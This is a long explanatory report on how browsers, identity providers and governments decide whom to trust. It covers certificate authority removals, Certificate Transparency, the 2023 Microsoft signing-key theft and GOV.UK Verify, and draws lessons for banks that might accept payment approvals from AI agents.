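Symantec first admitted to 23 such certificates, covering five organisations. Google's engineers then found more after searching public records for a few minutes, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 web domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Its first investigation had missed nearly all of the certificates, although those for unregistered domains were less dangerous because there were no websites to imitate.

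Symantec dismissed three employees. Google kept Symantec on Chrome's list, but required the company to enter every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016 in the public records that had exposed it.

### How public logs expose improper certificates

Those records belong to a system called Certificate Transparency, which works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs. Different organisations run the logs, and anyone can read them.
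2. Each log returns a signed receipt showing the date and time. The receipt is a promise to add the certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
4. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the receipts as well as the authority's signature. Chrome shows a warning if the receipts are missing.
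5. Programs called monitors read the new entries. If a certificate for a bank's domain appears that the bank never requested, a monitor can alert the bank, which can then demand its revocation.

The logs are append-only, so their operators may add entries but not change or delete them. Outsiders can check this with a Merkle tree. To build the tree, software calculates a number, called a fingerprint, from the contents of each certificate, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. The log's operator signs and publishes that top fingerprint.

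Suppose a log holds four certificates, A to D, with the fingerprints 12, 7, 30 and 25. To combine two numbers, this simplified log multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, adds the results and keeps the last two digits:

```
            88
          /    \
       71        15
      /  \      /  \
    12    7   30    25
     A    B    C     D
```

A and B give 3 × 12 + 5 × 7 = 71. C and D give 215, which becomes 15, and combining 71 with 15 gives 288, which becomes 88.

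To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only 25 and 71. A monitor calculates C's fingerprint, 30, combines it with 25 to get 15, and combines 71 with 15 to get 88. If the operator had replaced C with a certificate whose fingerprint was 31, the top number would have been 3. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only 20 numbers for a log of about a million certificates.

The operator can also prove that it has only added entries. If four new certificates combine to 50, the new top fingerprint is 3 × 88 + 5 × 50 = 514, which becomes 14. Anyone who kept the old fingerprint, 88, can repeat this calculation and confirm that the first four certificates have not changed.

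Cheating would be easy with two-digit numbers, but real fingerprints are so long that nobody can feasibly find two certificates with the same one. A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people, so monitors have to compare the top fingerprints they receive. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will also support certificates with this kind of proof built in, and authorities should start offering them in early 2027.

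An intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar would now have to log each false certificate publicly, or Chrome would reject it. But the logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and a browser will accept a logged one until somebody notices and acts. A small business that doesn't monitor the logs might never notice. The logs also don't show when a thief has copied a genuine certificate's private key, because the theft doesn't create a new entry.

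### 127 certificates or 30,000?

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the logs and found about 270 suspicious certificates, issued by several authorities and containing words such as "test". Symantec was responsible for 127 of them. According to Symantec's Steve Medin (2017, in *Symantec Response T*), all 127 came from CrossCert, a Korean partner that checked applicants and issued certificates on Symantec's behalf. Symantec's software had flagged the certificates, but CrossCert's managers overrode the warnings. The day after Ayer's discovery, Symantec revoked the 31 that were still in force, and it later closed the partner programme.

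In March, Google announced that the count had grown from the initial 127 certificates to "at least 30,000". Symantec said this was untrue and that the number was 127. The two companies were probably counting different things. Symantec had confirmed that 127 certificates were improper, while its four partners had 31,489 active certificates between them, according to figures Symantec gave during the investigation.

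Symantec couldn't show that its partners had checked the applicants properly, so browsers had no good way to tell which of the 30,000 certificates they should accept. But Google exaggerated if it meant that all of them were false.

Symantec had relied on outside audits to supervise its partners. CrossCert's latest audit could not have found the 127 certificates, because CrossCert issued them years before the audited period or after it. CrossCert also left some of its certificate-issuing operations out of the audit to save money, and the auditor's report didn't mention this. Another partner, Certsuperior, used an unlicensed auditor before 2016, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*.

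Audits of Symantec itself had found problems in 2015, including employees who could issue certificates without authorisation. Mozilla admits that it did not object when it received the audit reports.

### Removing a third of the web's certificates

As of January 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates. Its certificates accounted for 42% of the checks that Firefox made, though Google warned that popular websites inflated this figure. If Chrome had rejected all of Symantec's certificates at once, users would have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore them.

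Google first proposed to reduce the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates that Chrome accepted, from 33 months to nine, over several releases. Website owners protested. One found the plan confusing, and another accused Google of hurting "30,000+ innocent bystanders" to punish Symantec. After months of debate, Google settled on the simpler timetable in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017):

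| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2017 | DigiCert takes over the issuing of certificates, and Chrome will not trust new ones from Symantec's old systems |
| April 2018 | Chrome rejects certificates that Symantec issued before 1 June 2016 |
| October 2018 | Chrome rejects all remaining certificates from the old systems |

Symantec did not have to log all of its certificates before 1 June 2016, so the oldest ones were the hardest for outsiders to check. Mozilla planned matching steps for Firefox.

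Under the plan, Symantec had to let an independent company issue certificates while it rebuilt its systems. It chose DigiCert, then sold DigiCert the whole business instead of rebuilding. Customers could therefore keep the same brand, but they had to replace their old certificates.

### Entrust's broken promises

Browsers removed Entrust in 2024 over smaller faults that it handled badly. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* lists 26,668 certificates that lacked a required link to Entrust's published policies. None of the failures on the list gave anyone a certificate for somebody else's website. But Entrust at first kept issuing the faulty certificates, argued that the missing link didn't affect security and proposed changing the rule. The existing rules gave it five days to revoke them, but by 1 May, weeks after the deadline, it had revoked only 55%.

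Entrust blamed a misinterpretation of the rules in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024). That could explain the original mistake, but Entrust had also promised to improve after similar failures in 2020. Wilson, the manager of Mozilla's root programme, wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (2024) that the new promises were not meaningfully different from the earlier ones. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments.

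Browser makers can't watch a certificate authority at work, so they have to judge it largely by whether it follows rules that outsiders can check. Even a missing link can be a reason to end a company's business, since an authority that ignores a minor rule because it is inconvenient might do the same with an important one.

Chrome rejected Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Firefox rejected those issued after 30 November. Both accepted older ones until they expired, which gave most website owners time to switch. Entrust (2025) announced in January that it had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another certificate authority. By September, Sectigo (2025) had moved more than half a million certificates to its own platform.

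The cut-off was less orderly outside browsers. Ayer (2024) warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that many other programs copy Mozilla's list of authorities in a format that cannot include a cut-off date. As a result, most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones. Banks could have the same trouble with AI providers, because the banks' servers would check agents' credentials automatically and might not all apply a cut-off the same way.

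### Two months' notice, or none

In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued after 31 July by Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) again cited compliance failures and unmet commitments. Some of the affected certificates named Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, as their issuer.

Browsers can't give two months' notice to an authority whose keys are unsafe. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight private keys at the Indian authority eMudhra were so predictable that anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. The mistake dated from April 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* (2026).

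Chrome and Firefox blocked the keys on the day of the report, Apple after two days and Microsoft after three, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Chrome's users didn't have to update their browsers. But much other software ignores revocation and stayed exposed until it was updated.

eMudhra then announced that it was leaving the business. It had not convinced Google that its other keys were safe, so Chrome also rejected new certificates from its remaining root after 16 November (Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*).

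### Certificates that expire sooner

Shorter lifetimes limit the damage when revocation is late or software ignores it. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of website certificates in stages. If a thief copies a website's key at a random moment, the certificate will on average have half its lifetime left:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
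|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |

Short lifetimes also make it easier to remove an authority. Ayer calculated that Mozilla had to wait until January 2026 for the last of Entrust's older certificates to expire. If certificates had been limited to 47 days, it would have waited less than seven weeks.

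Short certificate lifetimes require website owners to renew more often, and a website will stop working properly if its owner forgets. Only 19% of businesses felt very prepared for monthly renewals in a survey by Sectigo, which sells software that automates them. As with agents' signed requests, short lifetimes also do little against a thief who has the signing key, which here belongs to the certificate authority.

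### Too much power for browser makers?

A few companies can decide which certificate authorities survive. *Entrust situation*, a DigiCert presentation by Rowley and Trzupek, puts Chrome's market share at about 65% in 2024. Few websites are willing to show a warning to that many visitors, so Google can effectively set rules for the whole web. For example, Google announced on 3 December 2026 that Chrome would stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027, giving affected website owners just over three months to get new certificates.

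Google also runs its own certificate authority. In sahsanu's thread *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, on the Let's Encrypt forum, someone joked that this might be why Google was acting against Symantec. Another commenter thought Symantec's rule-breaking was a more likely reason. Google's final plan did exempt a few independently run authorities that depended on Symantec's roots, and Google and Apple both ran such authorities. The exemption was reasonable because these authorities were operated and audited separately, but Google was still judging an arrangement that benefited it.

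Defenders reply that browser makers have used their power in public and for stated reasons. The record on Symantec supports this claim. Mozilla published each allegation with Symantec's response and struck out two it could not support. Google invited comments on its plan and postponed the first rejections of Symantec certificates from August 2017 to April 2018. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) adds that browsers themselves lose credibility if they keep trusting authorities that repeatedly fail.

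The defence is weaker for some other decisions. Google complained in 2017 that Apple and Microsoft didn't discuss such changes publicly before making them. Its 2025 announcement described "patterns of concerning behavior" at Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock without listing the incidents. In comments to Information Security Buzz, Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd contrasted this with Mozilla's detailed explanation about Entrust. Outsiders can look up the incident reports, but the system has no neutral body to which an authority can appeal a browser maker's decision.

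### Who could remove an AI provider?

AI providers have no equivalent of a root programme. Cloudflare could take a provider's agents off its list, and a bank could stop accepting the provider's signatures, but each would apply its own rules. No shared standard sets out how a provider must record a customer's approval, who should audit those records or where the provider must report its mistakes. A bank also has no public file like Mozilla's in which to check whether a provider has broken earlier promises.

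Browser makers have the most experience deciding which certificate authorities to trust, but they would have a conflict of interest in judging AI providers. Google makes Chrome and runs agents that compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If it managed the list of accepted AI providers, it could shut its rivals' agents out of banks and shops, or hesitate to remove itself.

Removal would also be harder on an AI provider's customers than on a certificate authority's. A website whose certificate authority is removed can get a certificate from another one and keep its address, and most visitors will notice nothing. A customer whose AI provider is removed can't ask a rival to vouch for the same agent, because the rival doesn't run the agent and never saw her approve the £400 payment. She would have to open a new account, perhaps show her passport again, set up another agent and link it to her bank.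 A start-up that signs requests with its own key might be able to keep its agent and change only the model behind it.

If the provider had merely been careless, banks could copy the Entrust approach. They would refuse to link new customers to the provider's agents after a certain date, but honour existing permissions until they expired. This would work only if the permissions had end dates. Banks might still be as patient with a provider that handled a third of all agents as browsers were with Symantec.

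If a thief had the provider's key, banks would have to block it at once, as browsers did with eMudhra's keys. All of the provider's agents would lose access to those banks, including those halfway through a task. Most customers could pay their heating bills themselves, but someone who used an agent because she found the bank's website too difficult might miss the due date. Banks could shorten the disruption by keeping their own record of each customer's approved payees and spending limits. Once the customer linked an agent from another provider, it could take over under the same permission.

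## Signing in through Microsoft, Apple or Facebook

Many websites already let another company vouch for their customers. A customer can click "Sign in with Apple" in a shop's app instead of choosing a new password, and the shop relies on Apple to have logged in the right person. This arrangement is called federated identity, and Apple is the identity provider. Federated identity is a closer parallel to an AI company vouching for a bank customer than website certificates are, because the identity provider vouches for a person.

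### How a website accepts another company's login

With single sign-on, one login at an identity provider opens many apps, and each app receives a signed token instead of a password, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Single sign-on*. Suppose the customer with the £400 heating bill wants to look at it on her energy supplier's website:

1. She clicks the provider's button. The supplier's site sends her browser to the provider's login page, along with the site's ID and a nonce.
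2. She logs in at the provider and agrees to share her name and e-mail address. The supplier never sees her password.
3. The provider creates a token that records the login, signs it with a private key and returns it to the supplier.
4. The supplier checks the signature with the provider's public key, which the provider publishes online, and then checks the token's contents.
5. If everything matches, the supplier opens her account and keeps her logged in for a while without asking the provider again.

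Under OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for such logins, the contents of the token might look like this, with invented values:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.provider.example",
  "aud": "energy-supplier",
  "sub": "7f3a91c2",
  "email": "customer@mail.example",
  "nonce": "x81kQ",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

- `iss` names the provider, so the supplier knows whose public key to use.
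- `aud` names the site that the token is for. If the supplier didn't check this, a dishonest shop could take the token she used there and open her energy account with it.
- `sub` is a permanent number for her account at the provider. It identifies her more safely than her e-mail address, which she might give up and someone else might take over.
- `nonce` must match the random value from the first step, which stops a thief from reusing an old token.
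- `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry, here an hour apart.

### Signing in with ChatGPT

OpenAI has begun to act as an identity provider itself. It presented "Sign in with ChatGPT" at its developer day in September 2026, as 杨 (2026) reported in *ChatGPT 账号可一键登录其他网站，Notion / GitLab 率先接入*. The first partners include the coding platform GitLab, the note-taking service Notion and the database company Supabase, according to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*. Partners receive the user's name, e-mail address and, if there is one, profile picture.

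A bank would need more than this login. It shows that someone could get into a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI asks only some of its users for a passport. The login also happens while the customer is at her screen, but her agent might pay a bill overnight on an instruction from the week before. The bank would want a statement about that instruction, and the token above has no field for one. The token also doesn't show whether the customer or her agent clicked the button.

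Partners can ask separately for permission to use a customer's data or act for her, but in OpenAI's examples, OpenAI gives the partner access. The marketing software company HubSpot, for instance, can ask for access to her ChatGPT advertising account. For the heating bill, the bank would instead have to give OpenAI's agent access.

Supabase automatically links a ChatGPT login to an existing account if the e-mail addresses match, according to Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026). If OpenAI accepted an address from someone who didn't control it, that person could get into the real owner's Supabase account. A bank would do better to make customers log in at the bank before linking the accounts.

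OpenAI's confirmation of a user's identity may also depend on another identity provider. ChatGPT's login page, OpenAI's *Get started*, offers "Continue with Google" and "Continue with Apple". A thief who took over a customer's Google account could use it to enter her ChatGPT account, and from there her accounts at OpenAI's partners. An outage at one provider can also block logins at the next. OpenAI's *Elevated errors impacting logins to ChatGPT and the API Platform* (2024) reports that a fault at an outside login company kept many people from logging in to ChatGPT for 16 minutes in August 2024.

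### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers used one of Microsoft's signing keys to forge sign-in tokens and read the e-mail of senior US officials without their passwords. The hackers belonged to a group with ties to China that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and affected more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

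Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for personal accounts, such as Hotmail addresses. Its staff replaced these keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 a replacement contributed to a major outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing them. It had meant to retire the 2016 key that March but postponed it, and it had no alarm to warn staff about aging keys. The key therefore still worked in 2023.

The hackers' key was for personal accounts, so it should have opened only personal mail. Microsoft had separate keys for business accounts, but customers wanted one place to look up both kinds, so it published them in a shared list. It then failed to update its token-checking software to tell them apart. As a result, the State Department's mail system accepted tokens that the hackers had signed with the personal-account key. A bank would make a similar mistake if it stored AI companies' keys without recording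 which company each one came from.

With the key and this flaw, the group could have entered almost any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted e-mail service. It could also have used the key to get into other companies' apps that accepted Microsoft logins, if those apps allowed personal accounts or checked tokens carelessly. Microsoft is confident that the group used the key only for e-mail. The Board attributes the fairly small number of victims to the hackers' own choices, since Microsoft believes they held back to avoid detection.

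### How the State Department noticed

The forged tokens carried a genuine Microsoft signature, so checking the signature could not expose them. The State Department noticed the intrusion from the hackers' activity once they were in. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening its mailboxes with those that normally did so. On 16 June the rule produced several alerts. It had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

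Microsoft first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into people's devices. Ten days later it realised they were using tokens its login system had never issued. It disabled the key and fixed the flaw within three weeks of the State Department's call.

The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had bought. When Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim, it switched on the fuller logs there, but it couldn't supply earlier records because it had never collected them. British victims also lacked the logs, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to verify what Microsoft told it.

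The Board wants cloud companies to give customers security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. That would help, but the State Department also had skilled staff who studied a very large log. A small organisation with the same data could have missed the intrusion.

A bank already has records of the payments it makes, but it would not have the AI provider's record of which approvals the provider had actually signed. If the provider sent each bank a daily list of those approvals, the bank could compare it with the approvals it had received and find any forged ones, which would be missing from the list. DigiNotar discovered its false certificates through a similar comparison. A daily list would come too late to stop the first £400 from being stolen, but it could stop the theft from continuing for six weeks.

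Microsoft also had difficulty warning individual victims, some of whom took its messages for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought his looked fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed his password directly. This was sensible, but a new password doesn't keep out an attacker who can forge sign-in tokens.

### How did the hackers get the key?

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, including a rogue employee and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably been in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its software fails. Under this explanation, the file had ended up on Microsoft's ordinary office network, where the hackers had taken over an engineer's account in 2021.

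Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November but didn't correct the public statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft had considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers were using the statement to judge whether Microsoft's service was safe again. A company that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't be sure that it has fixed the weakness or that no other keys were taken.

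Microsoft still thinks a mistake by its own staff is the most likely explanation, but it lacks the logs to confirm this. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". Microsoft cooperated fully with the review, so a general unwillingness to talk is unlikely to explain its silence towards customers.

### Limiting what one key can do

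The Board asked the large American cloud companies how they protect their login systems and recommended measures that at least one of them already used. Most would suit an AI provider that signed customers' approvals, though each has a weakness:

| Measure | What it prevents | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Keep keys in separate, isolated systems | A thief copying the key | An intruder who controls the signing server can use the key without copying it, as at DigiNotar |
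| Replace keys automatically, for example every month | A thief using an old key for years | A thief who is still inside can steal the new key |
| Use a separate key for each customer organisation | One key opening every organisation's accounts | A thief who gets into the key store may take them all |
| Tie each token to one request or session | A thief reusing a token that someone else obtained | A thief with the signing key can make new tokens |
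| Record every token and check against the record | Anyone using forged tokens | Outside services that accept the provider's logins can't make this check |

Separate keys would probably help banks most. Microsoft had one key for all its consumer accounts, and the flaw made it work for business accounts too. If an AI provider used a different key for each of 50 banks, someone who stole one key could forge approvals at only one bank. Oracle already requires a separate pair of keys for each organisation that uses its cloud.

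Amazon's cloud goes further and ties each signature to a specific action. For the heating bill, a signature would cover only a payment of £400 to the energy supplier. Someone who intercepted it could at worst send the same payment again, and the bank could reject the duplicate.

The recommended record of issued tokens is the hardest measure to extend to banks because the provider keeps the record. A bank would need the provider to confirm each approval, so an outage at the provider would hold up payments.

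The Board also wants companies to log every use of a signing key and keep those logs for at least two years after the key expires. The logs wouldn't stop a theft, but they could help a provider work out how one happened.

### A flaw that needed no stolen key

Better key storage doesn't help if the login system has a serious flaw. In 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found one in Entra ID, which many organisations use for their employees' Microsoft logins. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could have used it to take over almost any organisation on the service without leaving a trace.

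Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2025. On 4 September, it published a notice telling customers that they didn't need to do anything. Customers learned how serious the flaw was on 17 September, when Mollema published his findings, according to *Vulnerability CVE-2025-55241 in Entra ID enabled global admin takeover in tenants*.

Expert Insights reports in *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants* that there is no indication anyone exploited the flaw, though a successful attack might have left no trace. The outcome was still far better than in 2023. An honest researcher found the flaw first, and Microsoft could protect every customer at once by fixing its own service. Separate login systems would have limited the flaw's reach, but each owner would have had to install a fix.

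### Facebook's stolen access tokens

A provider's failure can also cause trouble for sites that did nothing wrong. Facebook discovered on 25 September 2018 that attackers had been stealing access tokens. These tokens keep people logged in, and anyone who holds one can use the account without its password. Facebook first estimated that almost 50 million accounts were affected. It reset their tokens and, as a precaution, those of another 40 million, according to Facebook's *Security Update* (2018). It later lowered its estimate of the accounts attackers had entered to about 30 million.

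People also used their Facebook accounts to log in to other apps. eWeek reported that Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, acknowledged on 28 September that the attackers could have entered those apps too. The following week, Rosen (2018) wrote in *Facebook Login Update* that the company had searched its logs covering all the apps that people had installed or logged in to during the attack, and had so far found no evidence that the attackers had entered any of them.

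About 90 million people had to log in again to Facebook and to any app where they used Facebook's login. Apps built with Facebook's official software checked every day whether their users' tokens were still valid, so they logged out the affected people automatically. Other apps might never have checked again after the first login. If an intruder had entered one of those, resetting the token at Facebook would not have logged the intruder out. Facebook built a tool to help the developers of these apps find affected users, but the developers had to log them out themselves.

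A daily check of a customer's link to her AI provider is frequent enough for a game or a recipe app. A bank would need to check again before each large payment, because otherwise it could check in the morning and still pay a thief in the afternoon.

### Apple, Epic and the players in between

An identity provider can also cut off a site deliberately. In August 2020 the games company Epic was suing Apple over the rules of the App Store, which Epic had broken by adding its own payment system to Fortnite. On 28 August Apple closed Epic's developer account, which Epic needed in order to offer "Sign in with Apple". Many people used that service to sign in to Epic's games.

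On 9 September Epic told these players that Apple would stop the logins as soon as 11 September. Anyone who hadn't switched to an e-mail address and password by then would be unable to log in, according to MacRumors' *Apple Disabling 'Sign in with Apple' for Epic Games on September 11* (2020). Epic's instructions, which Pocket-lint reprinted, were to log in with Apple one last time, update the e-mail address and set a password. Players who missed the deadline could use the "Forgot Password" page if Epic had their correct address. Otherwise they would have to contact Epic.

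That last group could have had trouble resetting their passwords. Sign in with Apple lets people hide their email address behind a random one, and Apple forwards the messages. If Apple had also stopped forwarding Epic's messages, players who had hidden their addresses could not have received the reset link.

The next day Epic announced that Apple had granted an "indefinite extension". Apple told The Verge that it wasn't doing anything to stop the logins. Later that month the Apple commentator John Gruber (2020) wrote that several people at Apple had told him there had never been a deadline, and that Apple's engineers had worked to keep the logins working. He had found Epic's story implausible from the start, because cutting off the logins would punish players and make developers distrust Apple's login.

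E-mails that Epic filed in court contradict Gruber's sources. One stated that Apple was "terminating" the service for Epic's account, as the developer Michael Tsai recorded in *Epic Barred From "Sign in With Apple"* (2020). According to a reader's comment under Tsai's *Apple Lies About Epic Again* (2021), Apple's lawyer wrote on 28 August that access would end in two weeks, and on 10 September that it would continue. In the second letter, the lawyer also complained that Epic had only just started moving players, although Apple's engineers had suggested ways to do it six days earlier.

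The reader argues that Apple's statement to The Verge was true when Apple made it. Tsai replies that it was misleading because it encouraged people to believe that Epic had invented the whole story. Tsai has the better case, because Apple had planned a cut-off and the statement gave no hint of it. Gruber was right that Apple had little to gain, which may be why it changed its mind.

Epic at least had lawyers, a famous game and two weeks' notice. Tsai quotes the developer Nathan Lawrence, who pointed out that a small company flagged for abuse by mistake might lose its customers' accounts.

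A second way to log in protects against this. Supabase, for example, still accepts GitHub and e-mail logins alongside ChatGPT. But an intruder needs to break only the weakest login, so a site has to protect the spare as carefully as the main one. The customer can already log in to her bank without her agent. A new shop that identified her only through her ChatGPT account would have no other way to log her in if it quarrelled with OpenAI.

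### Apple's rule on other companies' logins

Apple also required any app that let people sign in with an outside service, such as Google or Facebook, to offer Sign in with Apple too. Apple first gave the makers of existing apps until 30 April 2020 to comply, according to Marketing Dive, and later extended the deadline to 30 June. The makers of these iPhone apps already depended on Apple for access to the App Store, and they now had to let users rely on it for logins, even if the developers did not want to depend on Apple for both.

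In January 2024 Apple relaxed the rule to let developers offer an equivalent login from another company instead, as Tsai noted in *Sign in With Apple No Longer Required* (2024). That login must collect no more than the user's name and e-mail address, let her keep the address private, and not track her in-app activity for advertising without her consent. The rule has exceptions, including for business accounts and government ID systems, as a reply quoted in *Do I must implement the ability to sign in with apple?* shows.

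The rule gave people a more private choice than many apps would have offered on their own. But before 2024 only Apple's login satisfied it, even if a competitor protected privacy just as well. The later version achieves the same purpose without favouring one company. If banks ever set conditions for accepting AI providers, they could likewise describe the protection they want and accept any provider that offers it.

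OpenAI's login probably does not currently meet Apple's conditions, because it passes on the user's e-mail address and profile picture. In that case, an iPhone app that let people sign up with ChatGPT would also have to offer a more private login.

### What identity providers learn about their users

An identity provider takes part in every login, so it can build a list of the sites a person uses. When someone signs in with ChatGPT, OpenAI may record the app, the permissions she approves and whether the login succeeds. It may also record her IP address, a location inferred from it and details of her device. OpenAI needs much of this to spot intruders, since a login from an unfamiliar country could mean that someone has stolen her account. But a list that included a debt adviser and a clinic would reveal private information about her finances and health.

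When a user signs in to an app through OpenAI, OpenAI doesn't give the app her conversations or billing information, and the login doesn't show OpenAI what she does in the app afterwards. An AI provider that ran her agent would learn far more. To pay her heating bill, the agent might read her bank balance, her recent payments and the supplier's letter about her arrears, all on the provider's servers.

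Some security measures make the tracking worse. If a bank asks the provider before every payment whether the customer's permission is still valid, the provider learns when she pays and which bank she uses, even if her agent doesn't run on the provider's computers.

The provider could instead give her a signed credential to keep on her phone. The bank could check it with a stored copy of the provider's public key, and the provider wouldn't find out where she had used it. Every hour, the bank could download a list of withdrawn credentials and look hers up on its own computers. A thief might then be able to use a stolen credential for up to an hour after the provider withdrew it, so the bank might still want to check with the provider before accepting unusually large payments.

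## Governments that relied on outside identity checks

A benefits office can't ask a first-time claimant to log in, because she has no account there yet. The British and US governments have both dealt with this problem by letting another organisation check who people are.

### How GOV.UK Verify worked

The UK government built GOV.UK Verify as the default way for people to prove their identity to public services online, and began public trials in October 2014. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019), a report by parliament's spending watchdog, describes the process. Suppose the customer with the £400 heating bill loses her job and claims Universal Credit, a state benefit:

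1. She picks an identity provider from a list of approved companies, such as Barclays, Experian or the Post Office.
2. The company asks for evidence, such as her passport, and compares it with data of its own, such as credit histories. It can also query the government's passport and driving licence records.
3. If the evidence satisfies the company, it gives her a login.
4. She uses the login at the benefits department, which looks for her in its own records and decides whether to let her in.

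The government paid the companies about £22 on average for each new person they checked thoroughly, plus a yearly fee for each active account. It got much less than it had planned for:

| | Forecast | Position in February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services using Verify | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
| Sign-up attempts that succeed | 90% | 48% |
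| Benefits over four years to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million (revised estimate) |

Even the 48% figure overstates Verify's success, because it leaves out people who gave up before choosing a company and counts a sign-up as a success even if the department can't find the person in its records. In 2018, 38% of the people who tried to reach the driver licensing agency through Verify got an account, and 8.3% of those gave details that didn't match the agency's. Only about 35 in every 100 could use the agency's service.

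### What an assurance level promises

An assurance level is a graded standard for how thoroughly someone checked a person's identity. Verify used two. At level 1, a service needs to know that the same person has come back, but not who she is, which is enough for a shopping account. At level 2, it needs to know that she probably exists and is who she claims to be, for example because she is filing a tax return. The National Audit Office sets out five parts of the check:

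| Part of the check | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of identity | Not required | Documents such as a passport, usually at least two |
| Is the evidence genuine? | Not required | The company checks it, for example against passport records |
| Does it belong to the applicant? | Questions that only she could answer, or a check of her documents | Further questions, or a photograph to compare with her passport |
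| Signs of fraud | The company checks that she isn't dead | It also looks for identity theft and known false identities |
| History | Not required | At least 180 days of activity, such as credit card use |

The US standards agency, NIST, has a similar scale. At Identity Assurance Level 1 (IAL1), people state who they are, and at IAL2 someone has to check their claim. A provider certified only for IAL1 may not vouch for people using an IAL2 service, according to the tax agency's inspector general, TIGTA (2024).

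The level lets an office accept a check without seeing the passport. But it describes only how someone checked a person's identity, not who is using the account today or what she has allowed her agent to do. It would also vary within one AI company, since OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some of their users for a passport, so a benefits office would need to know the level for each claimant.

### People whom Verify could not identify

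The benefits department had planned for 90% of Universal Credit claimants to prove their identity through Verify, but only 38% could. The department expected to spend about £40 million over ten years on checking people manually.

Verify's design probably made this worse. The companies could not see people's tax or benefit histories, even though the government held them. They therefore had little to check for someone with no passport, credit card or loan, and such people are probably common among benefit claimants.

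The agency that pays farm subsidies adopted Verify in 2014, but farmers also found the process difficult, and the agency went back to its earlier registration system, with drop-in centres and a telephone helpline. Five years later, 85% of its customers were still using that system.

The tax authority, HMRC, kept its own login system alongside Verify, partly because Verify could not handle businesses or "agents acting on behalf of others", meaning people such as accountants. Verify could establish who someone was, but HMRC also needed to know whom that person represented, a problem that software agents also raise.

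In 2017 the government tried to attract more users by offering level 1 checks, which were easier but didn't establish who the person was. A review the following year found that this had neither increased the number of users nor lowered costs. An easier check helps only if departments are willing to rely on it, and most had no use for this one.

### Companies that left, and a department that could not

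Two of Verify's seven companies, Royal Mail and CitizenSafe, declined the new terms the government offered in October 2018. Together they had about 380,000 users. Their accounts would not move to another company automatically, so these users would have to prove their identity again and the government would have to pay again. If everyone came back, this would cost about £8 million at the old average price of £22 per person, although the new contracts were cheaper.

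The government also struggled to close Verify. In July 2018 its project reviewers recommended closing it as quickly as practicable, but Universal Credit depended on it. The benefits department then contributed £12 million to keep Verify running until March 2020, even though most of its claimants couldn't use it. The government told the BBC that such challenges were to be expected "at the forefront of new technology". That is a fair explanation for the early shortfall, but less so for the later decisions to continue, which the National Audit Office found hard to justify.

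The plan in 2019 was for private companies to take over Verify. Instead, the government eventually closed it and moved people to GOV.UK One Login, which the government runs itself.

### ID.me, Login.gov and the missing selfie

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), used a private company, ID.me, to verify the identity of people opening online tax accounts. They had to send ID.me an identity document and a video selfie, and software compared the faces. Members of Congress and privacy campaigners objected. In February 2022 the IRS announced that it would move away from facial recognition, and then let people choose a live video interview with an ID.me employee instead.

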